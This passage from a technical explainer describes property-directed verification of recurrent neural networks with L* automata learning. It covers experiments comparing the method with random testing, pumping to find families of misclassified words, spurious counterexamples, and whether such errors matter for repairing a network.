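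Later experiments also showed that a network can score perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule. *DeepDFA* (2024) reports using L* to extract automata from recurrent networks trained on Tomita grammars with 1% of the training labels reversed. For the second grammar, only two of six networks gave an automaton with the right number of states, but some of the other four also had perfect accuracy on the development set. For six of the seven Tomita grammars, Muškardin found words misclassified by networks with perfect training and validation scores.

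### Checking one property instead of the whole language

Finding the errors above required knowing the whole target language. Often one knows only some property that every accepted word should have, such as containing an @ in the case of the email network. A two-state DFA can check this property, and all three misclassified addresses violate it.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, build such a check into L*. The user supplies a specification, a DFA that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. The target language need not be regular. For example, valid XML documents don't form a regular language, but a DFA can check that every opening tag is followed somewhere by a closing tag of the same name.

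The method, called property-directed verification, replaces the equivalence query with these steps:

1. L* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A standard algorithm checks whether the hypothesis accepts any word that the specification forbids. Both are DFAs, so the answer is exact.
3. If there is such a word, the program runs it on the network. If the network accepts it, the program reports an error and stops. If the network rejects it, the word is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and L* uses it to build a new one.
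4. If there is no such word, the program draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any such word goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the program finds none, it reports that the network satisfies the specification.

Every error reported in step 3 is real, because the network has accepted a forbidden word. The positive result in step 4 means only that, with the chosen confidence, the probability that the network accepts a random word and the specification forbids it is below ε.

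The program can stop long before the hypothesis matches the network. A small, inaccurate automaton is enough if it leads to one forbidden word that the network accepts. To find words that the network wrongly rejects, the user runs the same procedure with the network's answers reversed and a specification that accepts every word the network is allowed to reject.

### Property-directed verification against random testing

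Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five letters, and trained an LSTM on each. They made up to five specifications from each DFA, 138 in total, by turning some of its rejecting states into accepting ones. Each specification therefore allows every word of the target language and some others.

The comparison covered three methods, with ε and the allowed failure probability both set to 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per run. "Random testing" draws words and compares the network directly with the specification on them. "Extract, then check" finishes extracting an automaton before checking it against the specification.

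| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time | Average length of the word found | Words run on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 of 138 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 of 138 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 of 138 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most errors. Property-directed verification found almost as many with a tenth of the words, and the words it returned were about a tenth as long, which makes them much easier to study. It also needed smaller automata than a full extraction, averaging 26 states compared with 319.

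The difference in time is less impressive than it looks. The formula used for random testing requires about 16.6 million words at these settings, so the 16 runs that found nothing probably continued until the ten-minute limit. Those runs would account for about 70 of the 92 seconds. The formula used for property-directed verification initially requires only about 16,600 words. With a similar formula, random testing could have stopped much sooner.

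Errors in these networks were also easy to find. The networks only had to exceed 95% accuracy on their training sets, so many probably made frequent errors. In the email network, however, errors are rare, and random sampling found none in 400 seconds.

The number of errors found also depends on how words are drawn in step 4. In a separate comparison on the 138 specifications, Khmelnitsky and colleagues found 109 errors when they drew words using the hypothesis and 94 when they drew them independently of it. A search guided by the network's scores found only 30.

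Khmelnitsky and colleagues also trained LSTMs to 100% accuracy on four languages, including the alternating bit protocol and a model of customers' actions on a shopping site. They then looked for small changes to a word, such as inserting a meaningless letter, that changed its classification when they should not have. All the methods they tried certified these networks as robust, with ε = 0.01. The search covered only words close to given examples, so it would not have found errors elsewhere.

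### From one error to a family

An automaton can also show how one error extends to many. In one experiment, property-directed verification returned the word abcee, which the network accepts and the specification forbids. In the hypothesis, reading abce leads back to the starting state. The words abcee and abceabcee therefore end in the same state, as does any other word made of repetitions of abce followed by e.

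This argument applies to the hypothesis, but the network may behave differently after the second or third repetition. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore ran the network on (abce)ⁿe for every n from 1 to 100. The network accepted all 100 words, which the specification forbids.

They then automated this, using a technique that automata theorists call pumping:

1. Combine the hypothesis and the specification into one automaton that keeps track of the states of both.
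2. Follow the misclassified word through it, and look for loops at each state along the way.
3. Repeat each loop between 1 and 100 times, leaving the rest of the word unchanged, and run the resulting words on the network.
4. Report a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of the 100 words are errors.

The program found a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 errors. The threshold is fairly lenient, since the network may classify up to 79 of the words correctly. The program also tries every loop it finds, so it has many chances to pass the threshold. The abcee family is much stronger evidence than the program requires.

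*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes another way to find a whole family of errors. The learner builds an automaton only for the words that the network accepts but the property forbids. If the result is not empty, the network certainly violates the property, and the user gets actual violating words and an automaton that approximates the full set of them. If the result is empty, the method gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

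### When only the automaton is wrong

The table above shows one drawback of extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards. Another is that the automaton may accept a forbidden word that the network rejects. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call such a word spurious.

For example, the last automaton that Weiss and colleagues extracted from the GRU for three kinds of brackets, using short sampled words, accepts ]]]}, which has no opening brackets. The GRU rejects this word. Someone who saw only the automaton would conclude that the GRU had failed to learn the most basic rule of the language. L* could have used the word as a counterexample to correct the automaton.

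The word [([a]]) looks like the same kind of evidence, since it is also badly nested and accepted by an automaton extracted from this GRU. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to run both words on the network, which takes a fraction of a second.

The opposite mistake, in which the automaton misses an error in the network, is harder to catch. After 9.5 seconds, the hypothesis for the counting network was the correct DFA for the target language, so it satisfied every property that the target satisfies. If the search had stopped within the next 85 seconds, checking the automaton would not have revealed that the network wrongly accepts aca11. The automaton would have provided no word to test on the network, so only a longer or different search could have found the error.

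### Whether such words matter

A network's mistakes on words like aca11 do no harm if it never receives such words in use. The searches also don't measure how often errors occur, because the equivalence test looks for disagreements. Three of the seven counterexamples for the email network were errors, but the network could still be wrong about fewer than one word in a thousand.

How much this objection matters depends on the network. People do type domain names into email address fields, and an email filter that accepts 25.net would let that mistake through. An attacker can choose any string. A language model can make the errors in its own output. After the prefix [([a], the bracket GRU gives the wrong closing bracket a probability of at least 1%, so it will sometimes write that bracket when it generates text. The objection is much stronger for a network that receives only machine-generated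 words in a fixed format.

The examples here only partly support the common reply that errors show which rule the network learned, even if the words themselves never occur. The word aca11 proves that the counting LSTM did not learn to require all five digits, so its 100% score was not proof that it had. But the LSTM accepts blw11 and rejects dnm11, and nobody could work out its actual rule from a dozen such words. A pumped family is more informative. If a network accepts (abce)ⁿe for every n up to 100, the user can describe the pattern and look for it in real inputs.

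A family of errors is also more useful than a few examples for repairing the network. Adding 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net to 40,000 training words would probably teach the LSTM little beyond those three words. Adding thousands of addresses without an @, of all lengths and endings, would fill the gap in the training data. The test set had the same gap, so it should include such addresses too. The retrained network will have different weights and may make different mistakes, so L* has to be rerun from an empty table.
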